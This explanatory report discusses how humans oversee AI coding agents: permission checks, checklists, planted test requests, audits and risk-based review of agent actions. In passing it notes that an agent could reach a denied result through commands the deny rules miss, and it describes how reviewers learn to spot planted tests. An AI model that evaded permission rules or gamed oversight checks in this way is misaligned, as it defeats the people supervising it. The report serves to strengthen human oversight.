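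It isn't clear why people with rules approved more. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. The researcher added some participants to this group without random assignment, but the gap was just as large among those who were randomly assigned. The whole study took about 11 minutes, so it can't show what happens when people renew their rules day after day. It does suggest that a start-of-day question achieves little if the usual answer is "ask me later".

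### A check for an overnight run

A useful check would settle as much as possible before the agent starts. Suppose the programmer wants her coding agent to upgrade a project's web framework while she sleeps. She could go through six steps before leaving.

1. **The goal.** The agent should move the project to the new version and get the tests to pass. It may not rewrite the tests to achieve this.
2. **The permissions in force.** The agent may edit a separate copy of the project, run the tests and install packages. The list also shows her old rule allowing any Python program, which she removes because this job doesn't need it.
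3. **What has changed since last time.** The agent has had an update. A colleague has also changed the test command, which now resets a shared database, so she switches the tests to a private copy.
4. **Actions that nobody can undo.** She forbids the agent to overwrite the shared project's history, delete shared data or send messages.
5. **When to stop and ask.** The agent must ask if it needs another permission, wants to change a test or would spend more than €40 on computing.
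6. **When permission ends.** Everything she has allowed lapses at 8 a.m., or when the tests pass if that happens sooner.

The limits in the fourth step need more than a sentence in the conversation, because an agent can lose instructions during a long session. She can put them in the settings as deny rules, but the agent might get the same result with a command the rules don't cover. Withholding the passwords for the shared database and project is safer still. Software can't enforce the goal so easily, because someone has to judge whether each change serves it. She can review those changes in the morning, as long as they affect only the separate copy.

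The fifth step raises a problem when she is away from her desk. If the agent asks for another permission at three in the morning, nobody will answer. Treating her silence as agreement would be assumed consent, so the agent should leave that part of the job and do whatever else it can within her limits, even if she wakes up to an unfinished upgrade.

The permissions and changes shown to the user should come from the software that stores the settings, not from a summary by the agent, which might leave something out. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should also show whether the user can reverse an action and how. One of their interviewees wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active.

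Mitchell and colleagues propose that people record their own view before they see an agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't influence them. The programmer would write down her goal and prohibitions before reading the agent's plan. Mitchell and colleagues base the proposal on earlier research into AI advice and have not tested it with agents.

### How pilots answer without looking

Airline crews run a check before each stage of a flight, such as starting the engines, taxiing and taking off. One pilot usually reads out an item and another checks it and replies. Degani and Wiener (1990), in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, watched 42 crews on 72 flights at a US airline without telling the crews what the study was about. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines and read incident reports.

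Some crews took out the checklist card at night but left the light off and recited the items from memory. Others just touched the card in its slot. Pilots often replied as soon as they heard an item, before they could have checked it, and some ran several items together. In the interviews, nearly all the pilots agreed that the procedure could become automatic, and some called this "sing-song". Many said they had at some time looked at a control in the wrong position and seen it as being in the right one.

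The habit of answering checklist items without checking them may have contributed to the crash of a Delta airliner at Dallas-Fort Worth in 1988. The crew had not extended the flaps for take-off, but when one of them called out "flaps", another gave the expected reply. The cockpit recording showed less than a second between the call and the reply.

A checklist can also fail when everyone follows it. In one report, mechanics worked on an aircraft while its crew was in Chicago between flights. The crew then ran a short checklist meant for brief stops, which left out the engine start levers because they should still have been where the crew had put them. The mechanics had moved all three, and the pilot noticed only while starting an engine. A session-start check that lists only the user's own changes would have the same gap, since a colleague or supplier may have changed something between sessions.

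Degani and Wiener recommend that pilots answer each checklist item with the actual setting, because they can too easily say "checked" or "set" without looking. The programmer might therefore type the name of the folder the agent may edit, instead of ticking a box marked "permissions reviewed". Degani and Wiener also recommend putting critical items near the beginning, in case of interruptions, and dividing long checklists into shorter ones.

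Degani and Wiener cite estimates from nuclear plants that people make about ten errors per thousand items on an ordinary checklist, but three per thousand if they can mark each item as done. Ticking items helps people keep their place, but they can still tick an item without checking it.

The observations show that experienced professionals recite safety checks even when a mistake could kill them, but not how common this is, because Degani and Wiener chose not to analyze the incident reports statistically and didn't count how often each habit occurred on the flights. They also didn't compare flights with and without checklists, so they can't say how many accidents the lists prevent.

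### A surgical checklist with two different results

Hospitals offer better evidence about outcomes. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which staff confirm aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. One of the first items is whether the patient has confirmed their identity, the operation and their consent.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) measured what happened when eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) studied nearly every hospital that performed surgery in Ontario, where the government had begun requiring hospitals to report their checklist use publicly.

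| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
| Patients or procedures before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients or procedures after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

The reductions in the first study were statistically significant, but those in Ontario were not. The checklist may still have helped in Ontario, since the margin of error includes both no reduction in the odds of death and a reduction of up to about 20%. But the result rules out anything close to the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues found.

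The mix of patients may explain part of the difference. About 61% of the Ontario procedures were outpatient operations, compared with about 10% in the first study, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. But deaths did not fall significantly among Ontario's inpatients either.

The hospitals also introduced the list differently. In the first study, each hospital had a local leader, support from management and a visit from the researchers, who pointed out gaps in its existing safety practices. Almost all the Ontario hospitals ran some kind of educational programme, but the province did not require formal team training.

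Both studies compared results before and after the checklist was introduced, so other changes could have affected the results of either one. Staff in the eight hospitals may also have taken more care because they were part of a prominent study. Haynes and colleagues found similar results whether or not an observer was in the room, which is some evidence against this, but staff knew about the project either way. A later Norwegian trial introduced the checklist to different surgical specialties in random order and found fewer complications, so the checklist can probably help under good conditions.

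Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after the first few months. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, which draws on an editorial by Lucian Leape of Harvard, casts doubt on such figures. At a Dutch hospital that also made the checklist mandatory, staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations.

Patients at the Dutch hospital were much less likely to die if staff had completed the whole list, but not if they had completed only part of it. But a team trying to save a patient who is bleeding heavily may have no time to complete the list, and Urbach and colleagues think such differences between patients probably explain much of the result.

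A completed form wouldn't show whether anyone had looked at the patient, so Haynes and colleagues also tracked six safety steps in the eight hospitals, such as giving antibiotics on time. Staff carried out all six for 34% of patients before the checklist and 57% afterwards. An employer could similarly count how often session-start checks lead someone to remove a permission or add a limit. If 500 checks in a row changed nothing, either the permissions were already right or people had stopped reading the checks.

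### When should the system ask again?

Asking at every session is simple, but the number of sessions is a poor measure of how much has happened. Someone who starts five sessions a day would get about 1,100 checks over 220 working days, most of them identical, while someone who leaves one session open for a week would get only one in that week.

Another possibility is to let permissions lapse after a period without use. Since Android 11, released in 2020, Android phones have withdrawn an app's access to things like the microphone and location if the owner hasn't opened the app for a few months. The app has to ask again if it needs the access later. This clears out forgotten permissions without any effort from the owner, but an app that someone opens every day can keep its access indefinitely. The programmer's rule for Python programs would never lapse either, because her agent uses it all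 the time.

Payment cards use a count instead. Under EU rules that took effect in 2019, a bank can let customers make contactless payments of up to €50 without a PIN. It must ask for the PIN again before a customer makes more than five such payments or spends more than €150 without it. This limits how much a thief can spend with a stolen card. An agent could similarly have to ask for consent again after deleting a certain number of files or spending a certain amount.

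The €150 limit is a better model than the limit of five payments because it reflects how much is at stake. But a PIN mainly shows that the cardholder is present. They may not have reconsidered anything, since people can type a PIN as automatically as train drivers press a button. A count also doesn't depend on what has changed, so the programmer could be prompted about 20 routine deletions but not about an update that gave a tool new powers.

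The best reason to ask for consent again is a material change, meaning one that could have altered the person's original decision. Examples include a new kind of action, access to more sensitive data, or a tool that can now send information elsewhere. A prompt that appears only after such a change should also be harder to ignore. As with updates to tools, it is hard to decide which changes count. Software also can't detect that the user has changed her mind.

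These triggers work best together. A material change should prompt a question immediately, even in the middle of a session. Unused permissions can lapse without a question, and a spending or deletion limit can contain the damage from permissions in constant use. The session-start check could then show only what has changed since last time, or one line saying that nothing has. It would still need an easy way to see everything, since the programmer's old Python rule is dangerous even though it hasn't changed.

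### A trial of session-start checks

No published study seems to have tested whether session-start checks help people oversee AI agents. The study of advance rules comes closest, but its participants set their rules once and used them for a few minutes.

A proper trial would follow developers for about three months, using their normal agents on real work. Researchers would randomly assign them to one of four groups:

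- a group that keeps its usual approval prompts
- a group that completes a check at the start of every session
- a group that completes the same check an hour into each session
- a group that completes it only after a material change.

Comparing the second and third groups would show whether timing matters or whether people simply benefit from seeing their permissions. Hossain and colleagues used a similar approach in their experiment on approval prompts, where two of the four designs contained the same facts, organised differently.

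The main outcome would be the share of out-of-bounds actions that go ahead. To measure this safely, researchers could occasionally insert a harmless imitation of such an action and record whether the user or the user's limits stopped it. They should also record how many legitimate actions people block and how much time the checks take. In the first and twelfth weeks, they could add to the check's list a permission that the developer never granted. If people notice it in the first week but not in the twelfth, they have started clicking through the check without reading it carefully.

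Suppose that people with ordinary prompts stop 14% of the imitation actions, roughly the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, and that the check raises this to 25%. Researchers would need about 200 people in each group, each seeing one imitation action, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. They could recruit fewer people by showing each person several actions, but three actions per person would not cut the number to a third because one person's answers tend to be similar. The trial should also look for harm, because developers who have just completed a check might approve more of the agent's later requests, as the people who set rules in advance did.

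## Do random and planted checks keep reviewers attentive?

A check at one o'clock can't ensure that the programmer is still reading at half past four. During the session, her employer could audit a random sample of her approvals, plant fake dangerous requests among the real ones, or have her briefly take back the agent's task.

These measures do different jobs, though people often treat them as interchangeable. An audit finds mistakes the reviewer missed, and may make her more careful if she knows about it. Planted items measure her catch rate and may also raise it, because they make dangerous requests less rare. Taking the task back is supposed to renew her involvement in the work and keep her skills fresh, but it doesn't measure how well she reviews.

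Suppose again that one in every 2,000 proposed actions is harmful, and that she approves everything unread. An audit of 20 approvals would have only about a 1% chance of including a harmful one, so a clean audit would be weak evidence that she is paying attention. Twenty planted items would immediately show that she isn't. But planted items don't measure how often the agent proposes harmful actions, so an employer needs both planted items and random audits. If auditors find four harmful actions in 10,000 approvals, and she catches 20% of planted items, the agent probably proposed about five harmful actions and she stopped one.

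### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage images for target objects. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have since found it in radiologists and airport screeners as well as students.

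How often each kind of target appears also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So a reviewer who reliably stops a common kind of bad request may still miss an unusual one.

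*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) sets out a common explanation, in which a searcher makes two decisions: how much evidence she needs before she calls something a target, and how long to look before she gives up. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence, and they may give up sooner. This is partly sensible, since an ambiguous shape is less likely to be a gun if guns are rare. But it is a bad policy if missing a gun is far worse than searching a harmless bag.

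*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. Sixty people searched for a letter T among Ls, and after a quarter of the searches they reported whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. Mind wandering probably isn't the whole explanation, because people took longer to answer "nothing there" when their minds wandered, whereas people usually give that answer faster when targets are rare.

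The difference matters when choosing a remedy. A break might help someone who is daydreaming, but someone who has stopped expecting danger needs a reason to expect it again.

The programmer's dangerous requests, at one in 2,000, are 20 times rarer than the targets in Wolfe's 1% condition. But she is reading commands rather than searching a picture, so the size of the effect may be quite different.

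### Bursts of frequent targets

Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven ways to reduce the effect, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback on their answers. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

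The feedback seems to have been essential. In the first experiment in *Curing the prevalence effect in visual search*, bursts alone had no lasting effect. People became more willing to report a weapon when weapons were common, then immediately returned to their old standard. The researchers had more success when they gave feedback only during bursts of 40 images, not during the long periods in between. Caruso and colleagues explain that people use the periods with feedback to estimate how common targets are in general, so they keep expecting targets after the burst ends. Feedback during the long periods could make matters worse, because nearly every message would confirm that there was nothing to find.

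Newly trained airport screeners responded similarly when they examined five sets of bags, of which only the fourth contained many banned objects. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that they did better on that set and stayed better on the last one, when threats were rare again. Only one set followed the burst of threats, so the test can't show whether the benefit would last until the next day.

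Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered the extra targets instead of grouping them. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary searches contained a T. Mixing 50 planted targets, each followed by feedback, into 250 ordinary searches improved detection about as much as a burst did and did not significantly increase false alarms.

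The benefit was narrow, however. In the next experiment, people looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, people got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking later showed that this was because people looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had met most often. An employer who plants only fake deletions might therefore train people to look for deletions without making them more likely to notice a leak of customer data.

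Becker and colleagues also planted far more targets than most workplaces would accept. One search in six was planted. At that rate, a programmer who gets 100 real requests a day would also get 20 fake ones.

Several seemingly obvious alternatives have done worse. Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which filming people improved their overall detection but did not reduce the low-prevalence effect, and showing them which areas they had not yet looked at made no difference. Another team eliminated the effect by asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target, but people then picked something every time. When researchers then asked whether the item really was a target, the effect returned.

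### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports already plant test items on a large scale. Their system, threat image projection, inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it inserted one. If it did, the screener looks at the bag again without the fake; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. The system also alerts screeners when they have missed a fake.

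There is some evidence that this improves detection. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that didn't. Screeners also said it made the job more engaging. But much of the performance data is classified, so outsiders can't easily check how large the benefit is or which settings work best.

There is better evidence that the scores reflect how well screeners detect real prohibited items. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's score was associated with nearly 50%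 higher odds of finding the item.

Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for the fake images. A score of 90% on the fake images therefore doesn't mean that a screener would catch 90% of real weapons. Scores rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they came to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, so many could have stayed in use for a long time.

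Planted threat images can look unrealistic to screeners. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 such images from their own airport and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a bomb passing through the solid heel of a shoe or a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems appeared in 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

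These flaws seem to inflate the scores only slightly. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers with 83 screeners, found that fake items at an odd angle to everything else were easier to spot. It estimated that without this flaw, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of fakes instead of 11.7%. Fake items that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to detect.

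A more serious limit is that practice on one set of threats may not prepare people for another. In a laboratory study of X-ray images, people improved with practice because they got better at recognising the targets, not because they searched more effectively, and their performance dropped when unfamiliar targets appeared. This fits Becker and colleagues' result with letters, and it suggests that the variety of fakes in a library matters more than the number.

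### What can thirty planted items show?

Suppose the programmer's employer plants 30 dangerous requests over several weeks and she stops them all. Her true miss rate could still be about 10%. If she missed one dangerous request in ten, she would have a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row, which is unlikely but not remarkable. In general, if *m* is the miss rate, the chance of catching *n* items in a row is

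(1 − *m*)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5% with *n* = 30 gives a miss rate of 9.5%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. To show that she misses fewer than 1%, she would have to catch about 300 planted items in a row. At one planted item per 50 prompts, that would take about 15,000 prompts.

A middling score is even less precise, since someone who catches 15 of 30 might really catch anywhere from about a third to two-thirds of such requests. Buser and colleagues found that airports needed about 100 fake images per screener to compare people roughly, and more than 200 on average before using the scores for decisions such as compulsory retraining. The number needed for programmers would depend on how much they differ from one another, but 30 items would probably be too few to justify disciplining anyone.

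Results from 30 items per person are more useful if the employer combines them across a team. If 20 programmers see 30 items each and catch 300 of the 600, their average catch rate is probably within about four percentage points of 50%. The employer can compare this month with last month, or one prompt design with another, without scoring each person.

The employer must also count refusals of harmless requests. Airports have trouble counting false alarms because screeners also reject many bags for ordinary reasons, such as an oversized bottle, and the records don't separate the two. To measure this, an employer could plant some requests that look unusual but are safe.

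All these calculations assume the planted items are about as hard to spot as real ones. A command to wipe the disk in the middle of a website redesign is much easier to notice than a plausible deletion aimed at the wrong server. The most useful items would probably come from the company's own record of past incidents, with the names and details changed. The software must also ensure that approving a planted item does no harm.

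### Taking the task back for ten minutes

With planted items, the programmer is still supervising. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested what happens when people briefly stop supervising. In three 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation like the one from 1993, an automated routine monitored the engines while participants did the other tasks.

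Midway through the second session, everyone in one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes, then gave it back to the automation. In another group, only people who had been missing too many failures took over. For everyone else, the task stayed automated.

All the groups caught few of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. The two groups that had ten minutes of manual control caught significantly more afterward. The improvement continued, but the experiment ended 40 minutes after automation resumed, so it can't show whether the benefit would last a whole shift.

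People chosen for poor performance tend to improve a little by chance, which could explain part of the gain in the second group but not the gain in the first, where everyone took over. Choosing only poor performers still spares people who are monitoring well from manual work. But outside a simulator, an employer doesn't know which failures people have missed, and would need planted items to decide who should take over.

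The experiment doesn't show why the change helped. Doing the task may have reminded people what a failure looked like, or it may have broken the monotony. If the reminder helped, the manual work has to expose people to failures like the ones they are supposed to catch. A programmer who writes a function by hand practices coding, but may get no better at noticing that a deletion command points to the wrong server.

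### A wider list of remedies

Mitchell and colleagues include both planted items and manual practice in a much longer list, which they sort into six categories.

| Kind of remedy | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Ask "what evidence would change your mind?" before a high-stakes approval; let people decide whether to see the AI's advice |
| Design of decisions | Define what the agent may do without approval; show related changes together |
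| Monitoring the overseer | Track review times and refusals; plant known errors; audit past decisions |
| Training | Practise the work without AI; learn to notice one's own lapses of attention |
| Scheduling | Enforce breaks; rotate people between tasks; share long jobs between shifts |
| Roles and incentives | Choose overseers who understand the work; separate them from people who benefit from approval; stop rewarding sheer output |

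They argue that breaks, rotation, planted items and audits have an advantage over most of the other measures because they don't depend on the overseer's judgement in the moment. A programmer who has stopped paying attention may skim a thoughtful question, but she still has to stop work when the software enforces a break.

EU rules say that airport screeners should not normally review X-ray images for more than 20 minutes at a time and must then stop for at least ten (quoted in CASRA, 2018). At a checkpoint, they can move to another position, such as searching bags, but CASRA, a Swiss security research centre, notes that this is harder for people who screen images remotely. A programmer who switches from approving one agent's requests to another's would have the same problem, because the work hardly changes.

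Yu and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers so that no one reviews too large a share of the agents' code, though a reviewer who keeps changing projects knows less about each one. They suggest having someone else inspect the work when a reviewer approves many changes in a row. The second measure suits code review better than command prompts. Someone who approved 97% of prompts at random would have about a 22% chance of approving any given 50 in a row, so a long streak would be poor evidence of inattention.

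Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections to their proposals, including that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The flight experiments somewhat support their reply, since extra practice with the automation did not eliminate complacency.

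Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they argue that people rarely study explanations closely and that a wrong explanation can increase misplaced trust. Better information also can't make up for an exhausting schedule or an overseer who doesn't understand the work. Hossain and colleagues' experiment supports both sides, because fuller prompts prevented many bad approvals but many others still happened.

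The last objection is that developers will make agents reliable enough to need no human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on future advances, while laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They add that training agents on human approval won't help if the approvals are careless. This is a fair answer to someone who wants to abolish oversight, but it doesn't address the case for having a program do more of it. If an automated reviewer stops far more dangerous commands than people do, as in Anthropic's experiment, an employer might reasonably pay for the program before paying for breaks.

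### What do these checks cost?

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners according to their scores on fake threats. Combining scores across a team would be less intrusive, but the employer would not know who needed a break or more training.

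Rewards and penalties also encourage people to aim for a high score. Mitchell and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. Screeners have reported recognising some fake threats because they look artificial. A programmer could similarly learn that strange commands unrelated to her work are always tests, and then score well without reading the plausible requests any more carefully.

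Tests can also distort the response to real danger. If one request in 50 is a planted threat and one in 2,000 is a real one, about 40 of every 41 threats a reviewer sees will be planted. She may refuse a real one but assume it was planted and that there is nothing to investigate. The software should therefore tell her immediately whether a request was planted. But Buser and colleagues note that airport screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no fake threat. Airports still need covert tests with real objects, partly so that screeners keep expecting that a threat could be real.

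A programmer who discovers weeks later that her employer has been faking dangerous requests may feel tricked, or may have lost confidence in an agent that did nothing wrong. Telling everyone about the tests in advance would avoid some of this. The screeners at the airport Buser and colleagues studied knew about the monitoring, and their scores still predicted who would do well in covert tests.

The cost of false alarms is easier to estimate. Suppose planted items raise the programmer's catch rate from 14% to 30%, but she also starts refusing 3% of harmless requests instead of 1%. She would make about 250 extra needless refusals for each extra harmful action she stopped. If each refusal wasted a minute at 60 euros an hour, they would cost 250 euros in total, far less than the 5,000-euro loss she avoided. If each wasted half an hour, they would cost 7,500 euros, and she would do better without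 the planted items.

The employer also has to use the results. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had been running fake-threat tests without learning all it could from them. The Government Accountability Office (2016), which audits federal agencies, recommended that the TSA collect complete data on the tests and analyse the data nationally. The TSA agreed and later had airports submit full results.

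Simpler remedies may work at least as well as planted items. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. Using a second screener takes more time but doesn't require a collection of convincing fake cases.

### Which remedies have researchers tried with AI agents?

In studies of people supervising agents, Hossain and colleagues' fuller prompts reduced bad approvals, but setting rules in advance did not help people block unwanted actions. Anthropic's experiment planted commands only to measure how often testers caught them. Each tester saw just one planted command, so the experiment could not show whether planted commands make people more careful.

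Mitchell et al. and Yu et al. proposed rotation and audits for people who supervise agents, but did not test them. The experiments on bursts, planted targets and manual control used X-ray images, letters on a screen and a flight simulator. They make it plausible that similar methods would help a programmer, though reading a shell command is a different skill from finding a T among Ls.

Researchers testing planted items as a remedy would need to train people with some items and measure the result with others. For a month, one group of developers could see one fake deletion request in every 50 prompts, with immediate feedback, while another group saw none. Both groups would then see a fake deletion request and a fake request to send company data to an outside address. If the first group caught more of the deletions than the second group but no more of the data transfers, the planted items would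 have taught them what to expect from the tests but little about reading requests carefully.

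## How many approvals should a person be asked for?

Breaks, audits and planted test items can help a reviewer pay attention to the requests she gets. Her employer could also send her fewer requests. She can't stop an action she never sees, so sending fewer reduces harm only if she reads the remaining requests more carefully, or if they include most of the dangerous ones.

### A reviewer with limited capacity

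Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this trade-off. A program gives each action that an agent proposes a risk score. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a person. She stops every dangerous action until she has done C reviews, and then becomes less reliable. On review number ℓ, her catch rate is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

If C is 25, her catch rate drops by two percentage points with each review after the 25th. By the 65th it has reached 20%, where it stays.

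Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions, most of them hard to judge. Turan had labelled 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or an outright block. The table shows how many of those 83 got through at each of three capacities.

| Capacity C | Share of actions sent to the person at the best threshold | Dangerous actions that pass at that threshold | Dangerous actions that pass if she sees everything |
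|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, about 35 of the 83 dangerous actions get through at the best threshold, compared with about 47 if the person reviews every request. The low-scoring requests add to her load and make her less reliable when a dangerous one arrives.

But Turan assumed the decline in reliability rather than measuring it, and acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption. If a person caught the same share of harmful requests however many requests she saw, sending her every request would stop the most harm, even if that share were small.

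The assumed curve also starts too high, at 100%. Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Those figures give some support to a decline, but they can't show whether it begins with the first request or after 25. Turan's simulation also leaves out recovery, although a real reviewer can take a break.

An employer shouldn't aim for 64% either. Two-thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, so the program could not let many through without letting through some dangerous ones. If only one action in 2,000 is harmful, a reasonably good program could let nearly all of them through and send the person only a few.

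Someone who supervises several agents will reach her limit sooner. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines failures including oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene".

### When asking less catches more

Suppose a person reviews a random fraction f of an agent's actions, with a catch rate of h. She stops f × h of all the harmful actions. If her catch rate would be h₀ when she reviewed everything, reviewing less stops more harm only if

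f × h > h₀

Her catch rate therefore has to rise by more than a factor of 1/f. If she reviews half the actions, it has to more than double, and if she reviews a tenth, it has to rise more than tenfold.

At the testers' rates, a person who reviews half the actions and catches 17% of the harmful ones among them would stop 8.5% of all harmful actions, compared with 5% for a person who reviews every action and catches 5%. Reviewing a random 5% of actions would be no better than reviewing them all, because even a perfect reviewer would then stop only 5% of the harmful ones.

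Halving the requests may not restore a programmer's early catch rate. If she goes from 80 requests a session to 40, she would stay in the range where the testers did better. But if she goes from 300 to 150, she will still spend most of the session past her fiftieth request and may be hardly more attentive than before. Even if halving works as hoped, more than nine in ten harmful actions would still go ahead.

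### What a random sample can find

A small random sample is more useful for discovering that an agent has a recurring fault. The reviewer catches a particular harmful action if it falls in the sample, which has probability f, and she then recognises it, which has probability h. She therefore misses it with probability 1 − fh. If there are k harmful actions and each has the same independent chance of escaping, she misses them all with probability (1 − fh)ᵏ. Her chance of catching at least one is

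1 − (1 − fh)ᵏ

A reviewer who checks 5% of actions and catches half of the harmful ones she checks has a 2.5% chance of catching any single harmful action. Her chance of catching at least one rises to 22% if there are ten harmful actions, and to 92% if there are a hundred.

On average, the first harmful action she catches would be the fortieth. Her employer can probably live with 39 repeats before fixing the cause if the agent keeps adding a package the project doesn't need. But if the agent is about to delete the customer database, she needs to stop it the first time, and with this sample she has a one in forty chance of doing so. Auditors who work from logs find harmful actions only after they happen, so they can only stop similar ones later.

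The formula overestimates the chance of finding a fault if reviewers have blind spots. Suppose a 50% catch rate means that half of all reviewers always recognise a certain fault and the other half never do. If one reviewer checks the whole sample, the chance of finding at least one of a hundred repeats is about 50%, rather than the formula's 92%. Dividing the sample among several reviewers would raise that chance.

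### Choosing by risk

An employer can get much more from the same number of reviews by using them on the riskiest actions. Suppose the programmer's agent takes 400 actions a day and she has time to review 20 of them carefully, or 5%. A program picks the 20 that look most dangerous, and over time its picks include 80% of the harmful actions. If she catches half of those, she stops 40% of all the harmful actions.

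| What she reviews | Her catch rate | Share of all harmful actions she stops |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 5% | 5% |
| A random half | 17% | 8.5% |
| A random 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| The riskiest 5%, with 80% of the harmful actions | 50% | 40% |

Choosing by risk also makes harmful actions more common among the requests she sees. If one action in 2,000 is harmful overall, about one in 125 of her requests would be. The experiments on rare targets suggest this could raise her catch rate a little, although one in 125 is still rare.

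Harmful actions that the scoring program ranks too low never reach the reviewer, so they go ahead however carefully she reads. On Turan's difficult examples, the program could send her every dangerous action only by sending nearly every safe one too. An employer should therefore also audit a small random sample of the actions the program lets through. The audit will rarely prevent a disaster, but it can show that the program keeps ranking the same kind of harmful action too low.

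Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as risky. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The "pragmatic" one labelled 87 actions safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. Because the reviewers were simulated, the numbers are weak evidence of how much people would disagree. But an employer has to decide how much risk to accept before a program can apply that decision.

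Some users decide which actions to review by what each action affects, which is simpler than scoring each one. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed Anthropic's customers about how they use auto mode. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, turns it off when working on production infrastructure, the live systems that a business depends on, and checks each action by hand. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health told it not to approve messages to other people. Kai Zhou of Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, had earlier built a tool that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. Anthropic published these accounts to promote auto mode, and they don't show how much harm such rules prevent.

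An employer can also avoid some requests by limiting what the agent can reach. Willison favours keeping agents away from data and tools that could cause harm. If the agent has no password for the live database, nobody needs to decide whether it may delete records there.

### Relaxing inspection after a clean run

Factory inspectors have long faced the same problem of limited attention. In 1943, Harold Dodge, a pioneer of statistical quality control, published a plan that adjusts inspection to recent results. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes its two steps:

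1. Inspect every item until *i* items in a row are good.
2. Then inspect only a fraction *f* of the items. If one of these is defective, return to step 1.

A complacent supervisor also checks less after a run without trouble. But Dodge's inspector never stops checking completely, and returns to full inspection after a single defect.

If a constant share p of items is defective, the plan leads to the inspection of this fraction on average:

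F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ)

Suppose the inspector needs 50 good items in a row before checking only one in ten. The table compares an inspector who never misses a defect with one who misses half, assuming that good items replace any defective ones the inspector finds.

| True share defective | Inspected by a perfect inspector | Still defective afterwards | Inspected by one who misses half | Still defective afterwards |
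|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 10% | 0.045% | 10% | 0.047% |
| 2% | 23% | 1.5% | 16% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.4% | 59% | 7.0% |

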